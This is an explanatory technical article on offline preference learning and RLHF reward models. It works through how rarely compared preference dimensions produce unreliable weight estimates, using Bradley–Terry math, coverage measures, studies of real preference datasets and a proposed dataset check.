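# Offline preference learning when some preference dimensions are rarely compared

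## What goes wrong when a preference dimension is rarely compared?

Offline preference learning uses a fixed set of people's past choices to estimate what they want. Each record shows which of two options a person chose, such as two films or two answers to the same question. From many such records, an algorithm estimates how much people care about each property of the options, then uses the result to pick new options for them. The method is a standard part of chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to score responses as the raters would, and developers tune the language model towards responses that score well. Recommendation systems can do much the same with logs of what users picked.

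An offline algorithm cannot collect more data. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that people accept this restriction when patients, students or users are part of the system, because good simulators of them are hard to obtain and experimenting on real people can do harm. However, the quality and quantity of the dataset then limit what any algorithm can guarantee.

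A very large dataset can still hold almost no evidence about something people care about. Raters may have compared thousands of pairs that differ in accuracy but only a handful that differ in tone. The algorithm will still output a number for tone, and that number can decide which response a user gets. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, describe such data as imbalanced, with some preference dimensions underrepresented.

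### From choices to weights

Call one record a comparison: a person saw two responses to the same prompt and chose one. To learn from comparisons, an offline preference learner needs an assumption about how choices arise from preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward, a single number for how much the person values it, and the chance of choosing response $a$ over response $b$ is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

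$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%.

Theorists usually also assume that the reward is linear. Each response $a$ has a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(a)$, and its reward is the weighted sum $r(a) = w \cdot \phi(a)$, where the unknown weights $w$ are the person's preferences. The chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ is then $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $x = \phi(a) - \phi(b)$ is the *feature difference*. A comparison can only show how the person values this difference, because whatever the two responses share cancels out. As Bower and Balzano (2020) point out in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, fitting the weights is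 then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The standard fit is the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the recorded choices most probable.

People do not always choose as if each option had one fixed score. Bower and Balzano cite an experiment in which respondents judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. Respondents picked one district over a second 100% of the time and the second over a third 67% of the time, but the first over the third only 70% of the time. If each district had one fixed score, the last figure would be at least as high as each of the other two. Bower and Balzano attribute the result to people judging by whichever features stand out in the pair before them. The Bradley–Terry model ignores this effect, so everything below that relies on the model has the same limitation.

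The word "dimension" has two uses. In the mathematics, a preference dimension is a direction in feature space along which responses can differ and people can have preferences. In ordinary talk, it is a named attribute such as brevity or price. The two uses coincide in Bower and Balzano's example of shoes, where the features are cost, width and material quality. They differ for language models. Liu and colleagues treat the features as the output of a pretrained language model just before its last layer, and nobody has labeled the coordinates of that output. Brevity may correspond to a combination of many coordinates. It may also be missing from the features altogether, in which case a linear reward cannot reflect it, however many comparisons between long and short responses are collected. A direction with almost no data may also have no name, so nobody thinks to check it.

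What one can always check is the *information matrix*. Take each comparison's feature difference, multiply it by its own transpose, and add up the results:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

If $v$ is a unit vector, then $v^{\top} M v$ is the sum of $(v \cdot x_i)^2$ over the comparisons, which measures how much the compared pairs differed along $v$ in total. Its minimum over all unit vectors $v$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$, which measures the evidence in the least-covered direction.

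### Three responses and a thousand comparisons

In a simple case, response A has features (1, 0), response B has features (0, 1), and a baseline O has features (0, 0). A could be the baseline plus a worked example, and B the baseline plus a joke. The dataset holds 1,000 comparisons, 990 of A with O and 10 of B with O. The true weights are 0.3 and 0, so people choose A over O about 57% of the time and are indifferent between B and O. The best policy always answers with A.

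Every feature difference is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the information matrix is diag(990, 10). Multiplying each diagonal entry by the variance of a single choice, $p(1-p)$, and taking one over the square root gives the standard errors, which are $1/\sqrt{990 \times 0.244} \approx 0.064$ for A's weight and $1/\sqrt{10 \times 0.25} \approx 0.63$ for B's. B's standard error is about ten times A's and twice the size of the preference that the learner has to detect.

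Suppose the learner chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. Its estimate of A's weight is accurate enough to treat as the true value, 0.3. Its estimate of B's weight is the logarithm of B's ratio of wins to losses.

| B's wins out of 10 | Equally likely sequences (of 1,024) | Estimated weight of B | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 638 | 0 or less | A |
| 6 | 210 | 0.41 | B |
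| 7 | 120 | 0.85 | B |
| 8 | 45 | 1.39 | B |
| 9 | 10 | 2.20 | B |
| 10 | 1 | infinite, unless capped | B |

The learner picks the wrong response if six or more of the ten coin flips are wins, which happens in 386 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, or 38% of the time. (Allowing for the noise in A's estimate lowers this by about one percentage point.) Each mistake lowers the reward by 0.3. The expected *suboptimality*, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one, is therefore about 0.11.

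If the same 1,000 comparisons had been split evenly between A and B, they would have misled this learner less than 1% of the time. But another 9,000 comparisons of A with O would leave the 38% roughly unchanged.

The errors also do not cancel. If chance makes B look worse than it is, the learner still correctly picks A, but if chance makes B look better than A, the learner picks B and loses 0.3. A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimated ones, and overestimates are largest where data are scarce. Ordinary checks are unlikely to catch this, because if a tenth of the dataset is held back for testing, on average only one of the 100 held-out comparisons will involve B.

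Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the failure can persist at any sample size. Their construction has four possible responses and $n$ comparisons, of which $n-1$ test one feature and one tests another. People dislike the feature tested only once, which has a true weight of −1. A rater will still choose the response that has it with probability 0.27, in which case the fitted weight is positive and the learner picks a response with the disliked feature. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1, because increasing $n$ adds no more comparisons that test this feature.

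### What the error bound controls

The general result behind these examples is a bound on the maximum likelihood estimate, Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. Write $\hat w$ for the estimate, $w^*$ for the truth, and $\Sigma = M/n$ for the information matrix divided by the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

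Here $C$ is an unspecified universal constant, $\gamma$ is the slope constant, $B$ is an assumed cap on the length of the weight vector, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The left side is a distance in the norm $\|v\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}$, so how much an error in each direction counts depends on the data.

The proof uses two quantities. The first is the curvature of the likelihood, meaning how sharply it falls off as the weights move away from their true values. Each comparison contributes $x_i x_i^{\top}$ times the slope of the logistic function, so the curvature is at least $\gamma\Sigma$. The second is how strongly chance in the recorded choices pushes the estimate away from the true weights, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the norm defined by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the bound. Both quantities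 shrink in a direction with few comparisons, but the curvature shrinks faster.

When every direction has some data one can set $\lambda$ to zero, and in the A/B/O example the bound becomes

$$990\, e_A^2 + 10\, e_B^2 \;\le\; K, \qquad K = C^2\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2},$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors in the two weights. An error of 0.63 in B's weight uses up as much of the allowance as an error of 0.063 in A's. The permitted errors form an ellipse about ten times as long in B's direction as in A's, which matches the standard errors.

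The estimate can converge in the data's norm while the policy stays bad. Zhu and colleagues show this in a simulation of their four-response example, with between 10 and 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size. The error in the data's norm falls as comparisons accumulate, but the policy that is optimal under the estimate does not improve correspondingly. They also note that the bound is optimal by a lower-bound argument, so a better estimator using the same records and assumptions will not remove the problem.

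A guarantee in ordinary distance depends on the direction the data covers least. For any error vector $e$, the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ times $\|e\|^2$ is at most $e^{\top} M e$, so the ordinary error is at most the error in the data's norm divided by the square root of that eigenvalue. Lemma 1 of Liu and colleagues similarly bounds the ordinary error by a slowly growing term over $\kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(M)}$, where $\kappa$ is their slope constant and $M$ is the sum over comparisons plus a small regularizing term, not divided by $n$. In the example, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 10 for the plain sum and 0.01 for Zhu and colleagues' average, and the two values differ only because the average divides by $n$.

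Bower and Balzano's earlier theorem, which assumes that the compared pairs come uniformly at random from all pairs of items, has the smallest eigenvalue of the average matrix in the denominator instead of that eigenvalue's square root. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, the penalty for imbalance would be a factor of 100 instead of 10. The standard errors computed above match the factor of 10, so the theorem seems to overstate the penalty, at least in a case this simple.

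These bounds show how the error scales, but they are too loose to predict its size. With the A/B/O numbers, a regularization parameter of 1 and 95% confidence, Liu and colleagues' lemma guarantees only that the error is at most about 18, even though their set-up already assumes that the true weight vector has length at most 1.

Much of that slack comes from the slope constant. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 0.25, and nearly flat at the ends. When people choose one side almost every time, a small change in the observed frequency therefore means a large change in the implied reward difference. If A beats O in 98% of comparisons, the implied difference is 3.9, and if A wins 99%, it is 4.6. Near 50%, the same one-point change moves the estimate by 0.04. Bower and Balzano describe the difficulty as inverting the logistic function at probabilities near 0 or 1,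 and their bound grows exponentially with the largest reward difference between compared items.

The constant $\gamma$ is the flattest slope that the assumptions allow. If features have length at most $L$ and weights length at most $B$, a reward difference can reach $2LB$, which gives

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues write $LB$ in the lemma's statement but $2LB$ in its proof. The proof is correct, because the difference of two vectors of length $L$ can have length $2L$. For $L = B = 1$ the constant is about 0.105, the value Liu and colleagues use. Raising $B$ to 3 lowers the constant to about 0.0025 and makes the bound over forty times looser. In the A/B/O example the actual slopes are 0.244 and 0.25, nearly the best possible, so the worst-case constant has little to do with why B's weight is uncertain. It is uncertain because there are only ten comparisons.

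All this assumes that the features are fixed and the reward is linear. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which Zhu and colleagues base their setup, could keep adjusting the features while it learned the reward. For nonlinear rewards, their bound has an extra term that does not shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

### Thin directions and unidentified ones

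B's weight is uncertain because few comparisons involve B. Collecting more data in the same proportions would fix this. With 100,000 comparisons in total, 1,000 would involve B, and the standard error of its weight would be about 0.063.

For some directions, collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. Suppose every comparison changes two features together, so that each feature difference is (1, 1) or its negative. For example, more detailed responses might always be more polite. The probability of each choice then depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, so weights of (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3) and (5, −4.7) fit any number of such comparisons equally well. Statisticians call the direction (1, −1), whose eigenvalue is exactly zero, *unidentified*.

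Bower and Balzano show that, with unlimited data, a learner can recover the weights if and only if the feature differences span the whole feature space, which is equivalent to the smallest eigenvalue being above zero. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) extends this test to a more general model that constrains the weights and accounts for which pairs of items people compared. The test then depends on the rank of a matrix, which one can compute before fitting anything.

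Counting how often each feature varies cannot replace that computation. Suppose 990 comparisons change both features together and 10 change only the first. The first feature varies in all 1,000 comparisons and the second in 990, so coverage looks very good by this count. But the smallest eigenvalue is about 5, half its value in the A/B/O example, because the data contain little information about the contrast between the two features, which counting each feature separately does not measure.

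When the data don't identify a direction, a learner will usually still produce an estimate for it. Zhu and colleagues' estimator takes any one of the tied solutions. Liu and colleagues add a penalty on long weight vectors, which in the case of (1, 1) splits the sum evenly, so a total of 0.3 becomes roughly 0.15 and 0.15. This even split comes from the penalty, regardless of how people really felt about the two features. The penalty also adds a positive amount to every eigenvalue of the matrix in their bound, so a positive smallest eigenvalue in that matrix doesn't show that the data identify the weights. Checking this requires the matrix without the added amount.

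In Bower and Balzano's model, a rater uses only the features that stand out in a given pair, so the identification condition applies to the feature differences that remain after the ignored features are removed. A dataset can therefore include pairs that differ in a feature but provide no evidence about how raters value it, because a more noticeable feature also differed in each of those pairs.

That case still assumes that the analyst knows which features the rater used. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a stronger negative result for when the analyst doesn't know this. In its model, each choice depends on the reward difference, a multiplier for how much attention the rater paid, and a default leaning towards one option. For any candidate rewards and attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice frequencies exactly. Even in a simple case, a 57% preference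 for A over O could come from a reward difference of 0.3 with full attention or 0.6 with half. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help, even in well-covered directions. The figure of 0.3 for A is justified only if we assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Which directions a good choice depends on

The smallest eigenvalue is a worst-case measure. It describes the least-covered direction even if no decision depends on that direction, and often none does. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never varies, so its weight is unidentified and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The choice between the responses doesn't depend on that weight, since both have the same value for the first feature. They handle this case by subtracting a common reference vector from all the features,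 which leaves every choice unchanged and removes the apparent lack of coverage.

The smallest eigenvalue also depends on the units of the features. If B's feature is measured on a scale ten times finer, so that B has features (0, 10), the information matrix becomes diag(990, 1000) and the smallest eigenvalue rises from 10 to 990, which makes the dataset look balanced. But B's reward is now ten times its weight, and the weight has a standard error of 0.063. The reward's standard error is therefore still 0.63, and the learner still picks B 38% of the time.

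A better measure starts from the decision. To compare two responses with feature difference $x$, the learner needs $w \cdot x$ and nothing more, and its error there is at most

$$\sqrt{x^{\top} M^{-1} x} \;\times\; \|\hat w - w^*\|_M.$$

The bound above limits the second factor, which is the same for every decision. The first factor measures how well the data cover a particular decision, and it does not depend on the choice of units. It is 0.032 for A against O, 0.316 for B against O, and 0.318 for A against B, a pair nobody compared. The uncertainty in choosing between A and B is almost entirely B's uncertainty, which the 990 comparisons of A do not reduce.

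*Coverage* here means how much the comparisons reveal about the directions that a given policy's choices depend on. Offline reinforcement learning theory, which deals with policies that may take many steps in sequence, has long distinguished coverage of every policy the learner might output (global coverage) from coverage of one target policy, usually the best one (single-policy coverage). *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines single-policy coverage as the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, between how often the policy visits the pair and how often the pair appears in the data. Global coverage is the maximum of that ratio over all policies and is often far larger.

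Conditions on the smallest eigenvalue are global coverage conditions. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, interprets a large smallest eigenvalue to mean that the data cover every direction in feature space. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) assumes that the smallest eigenvalue is positive, so data collection must explore every feature dimension. Under this assumption, its guarantee holds against all policies at once, which the paper notes is stronger than competing with the best policy alone. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) makes a weaker assumption. The average features of one optimal policy must lie within the span of the data and must not extend too far in directions the data cover weakly, but the data need not cover anything else. These three works learn from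 observed rewards instead of comparisons, so their matrices are built from features rather than the feature differences used in preference learning, but the distinction between covering every direction and covering one optimal policy still applies.

Good single-policy coverage makes it possible to learn a good policy but doesn't guarantee it. The A/B/O dataset has excellent single-policy coverage: the best policy picks A, whose coverage factor is 1.005 in Zhu and colleagues' scaling, compared with 10 for B. In their four-response construction, the best response also lies entirely along the well-tested feature. In both cases, the data were sufficient to identify a good response, but a learner that relied on its estimates failed because its estimate for a different response was wrong.

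Nobody can verify from the records whether the comparisons cover the best policy well, either. If the true weights were swapped, so that people liked B's feature and not A's, the same 1,000 comparisons would cover the best policy very poorly. Coverage therefore depends on B's weight, which the data don't determine. A condition on the smallest eigenvalue is stricter than a good decision requires, but the eigenvalue can be computed in advance.

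### Three meanings of "robust"

A learner could be robust to imbalanced data by estimating the rare dimension accurately. In the example, its estimate of B's weight would have to be close to 0, and ten comparisons that are effectively coin flips cannot reliably produce such an estimate. Estimating B's weight as precisely as A's would take about 970 comparisons of B with O. With fewer, the learner needs either evidence from outside the dataset or an assumption in its place. That evidence could be other people's comparisons or new ones. Active selection, for example, collects new comparisons by asking people to label the pairs that the existing data leave most uncertain.

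A learner can choose well even when its estimates are inaccurate. If it always answers with A, it is always right, however inaccurate its estimate of B is. *Pessimism* aims for this kind of robustness by ranking policies on a lower confidence bound on their value instead of the estimate itself.

The learner, or the people running it, can also honestly report that B's weight lies within about 1.2 of the estimate in either direction, and let others decide whether that is good enough. Reporting does not guarantee a good choice, since a learner can report the wide interval and still pick B. A record of good choices also does not show that the estimates are sound. If people's weight on B were 1 instead of 0, the learner that always answers with A would lose 0.7 on every response, and the wide interval would be the only warning.

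## Which dimensions do real preference datasets leave thin?

The A/B/O example assumed a split of 990 comparisons to 10. In preference data for language models, the split depends mostly on which responses the raters see, and language models usually write those responses. If the models rarely write a certain kind of response, raters can rarely choose or reject it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether model-written responses match the range of what people want. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and three responses to each. One response was balanced, and the other two reflected opposite ends of a value dimension. For 70% of the prompts, this was one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and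 survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression values (individual autonomy). The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and, for each, chose among the three responses and a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

In every country, people's preferences clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the English responses were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. This figure overstates the match because it counts everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian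 and Portuguese, though less strongly, while some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. GPT-4o classified the model responses, and its accuracy on the hand-written ones was 80–91%.

How often a rater would have a choice at all matters more for a preference dataset. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses independently from the same model, since four is about the most that raters usually see. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values.

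The evidence for the broader claim that language models all give much the same answers is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured the similarity between the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired responses from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

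Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to unrelated prompts are too easy a baseline. They found that 20–32% of pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also score above 0.8. The pairs in the original study pass that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but neither group measured how similar people's own answers would be. Two responses can also be very similar overall and still differ in the respect that people disagree about, so the value labels that Zhang and colleagues used are more informative about coverage than any overall similarity score.

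### Why more labels do not fill the gap

If a share $p$ of a model's responses have some attribute, two independently drawn responses differ in it with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when $p$ is one half but about 2% when $p$ is 1% or 99%, so an attribute is rarely compared when nearly all responses have it or nearly all lack it.

Hiring more raters to judge the same pairs doesn't change this. Each extra judgment adds another copy of the same feature difference to the information matrix, so if no pair differs along some direction, the evidence about that direction stays at zero whether one person or 25 people judge each pair. Extra raters show how much people disagree about the differences that are present. Drawing more pairs from the same models helps if the attribute varies at all, but at $p$ = 1% it takes about 50 new pairs to get one in which the attribute differs.

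Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the candidate responses. They used the prompts from PRISM, a dataset of 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 raters, and prepared three versions of the responses:

- independent samples from one Llama model;
- the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 different models;
- sets of four that one Llama model wrote together, after a request for responses that "represent diverse values".

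GPT-4o labeled every pair by choosing the response that better fitted a given set of values, such as traditional values. All three versions therefore used the same labeling rule and differed only in their responses. The researchers then trained two Llama models on the labels with several standard methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

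Models fine-tuned on the first two versions expressed the target value more than the original model did about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the third version did so around 70–90% of the time. So one model asked for variety produced more useful data than 21 models sampled independently. Training improved even for secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models express by default. This fits the formula above, because an attribute that most responses share is also rarely compared.

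GPT-4o both labeled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows how well these methods learn GPT-4o's judgments. Human raters might be harder or easier to learn from. Rarity may also not be the whole explanation. If 15% of independent sets of four contain a traditional response, and the chance is the same for every prompt, then about 4% of responses are traditional and about 8% of pairs differ in this respect. Roughly 760 informative pairs in every 10,000 would be plenty for estimating one weight in the linear model. But GPT-4o also had to pick a winner in the other 92% of pairs, where the responses differed little, and a large network trained on all the pairs may have mostly fitted those choices.

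### What the compared responses do differ in

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if a dataset's paired responses differ in the relevant respect, and expressed if that difference predicts which response raters choose.

To find the measurable preferences, the researchers subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network described each difference using about four features from a fixed list of 32. A language model then read example pairs and named each feature. They applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

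*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives direct counts for two attributes chosen in advance. The counts come from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four raters. Dropping ties left 30,847 judgments. The table combines the counts for both attributes with a selection from Movva and colleagues.

| Dataset | How the two responses differ | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
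| MultiPref | one is at least 1.5 times as long | 58.7% |
| LMArena (public votes on chatbot answers) | headings, lists and bold type | 45% |
| MultiPref | only one contains Markdown formatting | 26.4% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | direct advice instead of clarifying questions | 24% |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | 23% |
| LMArena | refuses the request | 16% |
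| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | 13% |
| PRISM | gives substantive information about abortion | 4% |

The most common differences in the table concern form: length, layout, and whether the response answers directly. But the exact shares depend on how each difference is defined. The MultiPref figure for length is 58.7%, but it drops to 21% if "longer" means at least three times as long and rises to 99.5% if any difference in length counts.

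How the responses were generated also strongly affects which dimensions get compared. Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset by asking one model for diverse responses, and its raters received the same instruction as PRISM's, to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Responses in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps.

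Even the dimension with the lowest figure in the table is not thin in the sense of the A/B/O example. PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons, so 4% is at most about 1,100. If nothing else varied along with the feature, that would be enough to estimate its weight with a standard error of about 0.06. The thin dimensions are more likely to be missing from the list, because an autoencoder with only 32 features will tend to learn common differences. Rare ones contribute little to its training objective. Researchers therefore have to look for a missing dimension specifically. Ferrara and colleagues wanted to study names that signal gender or race, but they know of no public dataset that has both identified raters and responses containing such markers, so they added the names themselves.

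A dimension can also be well covered overall but missing from the prompts where it matters. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize sustainability have a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Since 75% of the raters describe themselves as center or left-leaning, Movva and colleagues doubt that this reflects indifference to the environment. They read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A learner that fits one weight for sustainability would also penalize it in responses to questions about the environment. The mix of topics also varies a good deal between datasets. Among conversations that involve a claim, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that those in HH-RLHF were mostly factual, whereas Community Alignment had relatively more about morality and relationships.

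Even when a dataset compares a dimension often, the comparisons don't establish why raters prefer one response. In MultiPref, the longer response wins 73% of the judgments where one is much longer. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can separate a real benefit of length from a bias towards length that all raters share.

### Density ratios are a different measure

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that coverage is very poor in practice. It cites a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, in which the average density ratio during RLHF training exceeds $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The density ratio is the probability the trained policy gives a response divided by the probability the initial model gave it. The average must be over the trained policy's responses, since over the initial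 model's responses it can't exceed 1. Ye and colleagues also compared two of Google's Gemma models, treating one as the source of the other's training data, and found that the average logarithm of the ratio (the KL divergence) was 456.4. They conclude that an algorithm is unlikely to learn the best policy from a dataset collected beforehand.

These ratios are so large partly because responses are long. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If training makes each of 512 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about $e^{25}$.

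A more recent measurement by Ferrara and colleagues is much smaller. In one experiment with a language model of half a billion parameters, DPO produced a KL divergence of 0.037 per token from the reference policy, the model before preference training. Over an average response of 213 tokens, the total is about 8, so the trained model's probability for a response is typically a few thousand times the reference policy's. The model was small and the training short, so larger runs may well move further from the reference policy.

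Neither figure measures coverage in feature space. In the A/B/O example, suppose a policy always gives a reworded version of A that has the same features but never appears in the data. Its density ratio is infinite, yet the learner learns as much about the reworded version as about the original from the 990 comparisons of A. A policy that always answers with B has a ratio of only 200, because B makes up 10 of the 2,000 responses in the dataset, but the learner wrongly picks B 38% of the time.

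The theorem that Ye and colleagues prove doesn't use the density ratio directly. It uses a coverage coefficient, which compares how wrong a candidate preference model could be about the target policy's choices with how wrong it is on the data. Write $e$ for the model's error and $R$ for the largest density ratio between the target policy's comparisons and those in the data. Then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\, e\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\, e^2 \;\le\; R\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\, e^2,$$

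so the coefficient is at most $R$. A huge $R$ allows the coefficient to be huge but doesn't show that it is. When the reward is linear in known features, their own example uses the feature-space measure from the previous section, applied to the average features of two policies. The density-ratio evidence is therefore most worrying if one doubts that the features capture what people care about, because then a learner cannot safely generalize from one wording to another.

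### Checking a dataset before training on it

Anyone with access to the responses can run a check based on the feature-space measure. Its first three steps need no preference labels, so developers can do them before paying raters.

1. Compute the feature difference for every pair of responses. Use the features that the learner will use, such as the reward model's output just before its last layer. A general text embedding is a substitute if the reward model doesn't exist yet.

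2. Build the information matrix without any added penalty and look at its eigenvalues. Any eigenvalue of zero means an unidentified direction. To see what a direction means, read the pairs that differ most along it, as Movva and colleagues do for their features, and check the proposed name on pairs that played no part in choosing it.

3. Measure the uncertainty of the contrasts that the intended policy relies on. Take prompts from the planned use, generate a response from the intended policy and one from an alternative such as the reference policy, and compute their feature difference $x$. If $x$ has a component in an unidentified direction, the data cannot settle the comparison. Otherwise, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is at least roughly $2\sqrt{x^{\top}M^{-1}x}$, because the slope of the logistic function is never more than a quarter. For B against O this gives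 0.63, matching the earlier calculation. Compare the result with the smallest reward difference that would matter.

4. Test the trained model on pairs built to differ in one attribute. Ferrara and colleagues made 1,462 such pairs by copying a response and signing the two copies with different names.

Step 2 rarely gives a clear answer by itself, because embeddings have many directions with little variation and usually no obvious cutoff for calling a direction uncovered. When Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed embeddings of 750 metaphors on a single topic, the eigenvalues declined smoothly, and it took 60 to 110 directions to account for 90% of the variance. A summary such as the effective rank doesn't solve this. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares, so two equal eigenvalues give 2 and two very unequal ones give a value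 near 1. The A/B/O dataset has an effective rank of about 1.06. A dataset a hundred times larger with the same proportions would have the same effective rank, even though it would contain 1,000 comparisons of B. Step 3 accounts for the amount of data and ignores directions that no decision depends on, so it deserves more weight.

The pairs in step 4 are useful because ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once. Ferrara and colleagues simulated raters who favored names that signal a woman by an average of 1.00 on the log-odds scale. Pairs that differed only in such a name gave an estimate of 0.95. Across all pairs in which only one response had such a name, the estimate was 0.71, because differences in quality obscured the effect.

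Changing a response's tone without also changing its length or fluency is harder than swapping a name. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) therefore compares how much the two responses in each pair differ on the intended criterion with how much they differ in overall quality. Pairs that differed mostly on the criterion made better training data than the same number of other pairs.

If the trained model's score changes a lot when only the attribute changes, and step 3 found high uncertainty about that attribute, the change in score may come from chance or from a default in the training method. Finding out whether people agree with the change in score requires asking them about those pairs.

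### Where the check can mislead

As the previous section showed, the eigenvalues depend on the units of the features, but the uncertainty in step 3 does not, provided the matrix contains no added penalty. Dividing the eigenvalues by their total corrects only the overall scale, so they still depend on the units.

A neural network's features also change as it trains, so a direction that looks well covered at the start may be poorly covered by the end. The first three steps therefore need to be repeated on the trained model. Comparing directions between separately trained models is harder because, as *Janus-MOPD* (2026) points out, the models may represent the same information along different axes. It makes more sense to compare how uncertain each model is about the same pairs of responses.

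The most serious limit is that the check can only find gaps in dimensions that the features express. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used one reward model's features to look for individual raters' preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment. It found none that were reproducible, but warns that such preferences may exist in a form the method cannot recover. The check could miss even a dimension as basic as correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether a response is correct. With those embeddings, a dataset in which no pair differed in correctness could still pass the first three steps.

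## Can reweighting the existing comparisons correct the imbalance?

If a dataset has 99 times as many comparisons of A as of B, an obvious fix is to make each comparison of B count 99 times as much. *Importance weighting* does this by multiplying each comparison's loss by a weight, usually its frequency in some target distribution divided by its frequency in the data. *Resampling* instead changes how often each comparison appears in training, by repeating rare ones (oversampling) or dropping common ones (undersampling).

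Suppose the target for the A/B/O dataset is an even split between the two kinds of comparison. A's comparisons make up 99% of the data, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. B's make up 1%, so each gets 0.5/0.01, or 50. If the loss has no other terms, only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can use 1 and 99.

### Ten comparisons counted 99 times

With weights $\omega_i$, the learner minimizes

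$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \log \sigma(y_i\, w \cdot x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the person chose the first response and −1 otherwise. In the A/B/O dataset, no comparison involves both A and B. The loss is therefore a sum over A's comparisons, which depends only on A's weight, plus 99 times a sum over B's comparisons, which depends only on B's weight. Multiplying a function by 99 does not move its minimum. If B won seven of its ten comparisons, the estimate is log(7/3), or 0.85, with or without the importance weights. The learner still picks B 38% of the time.

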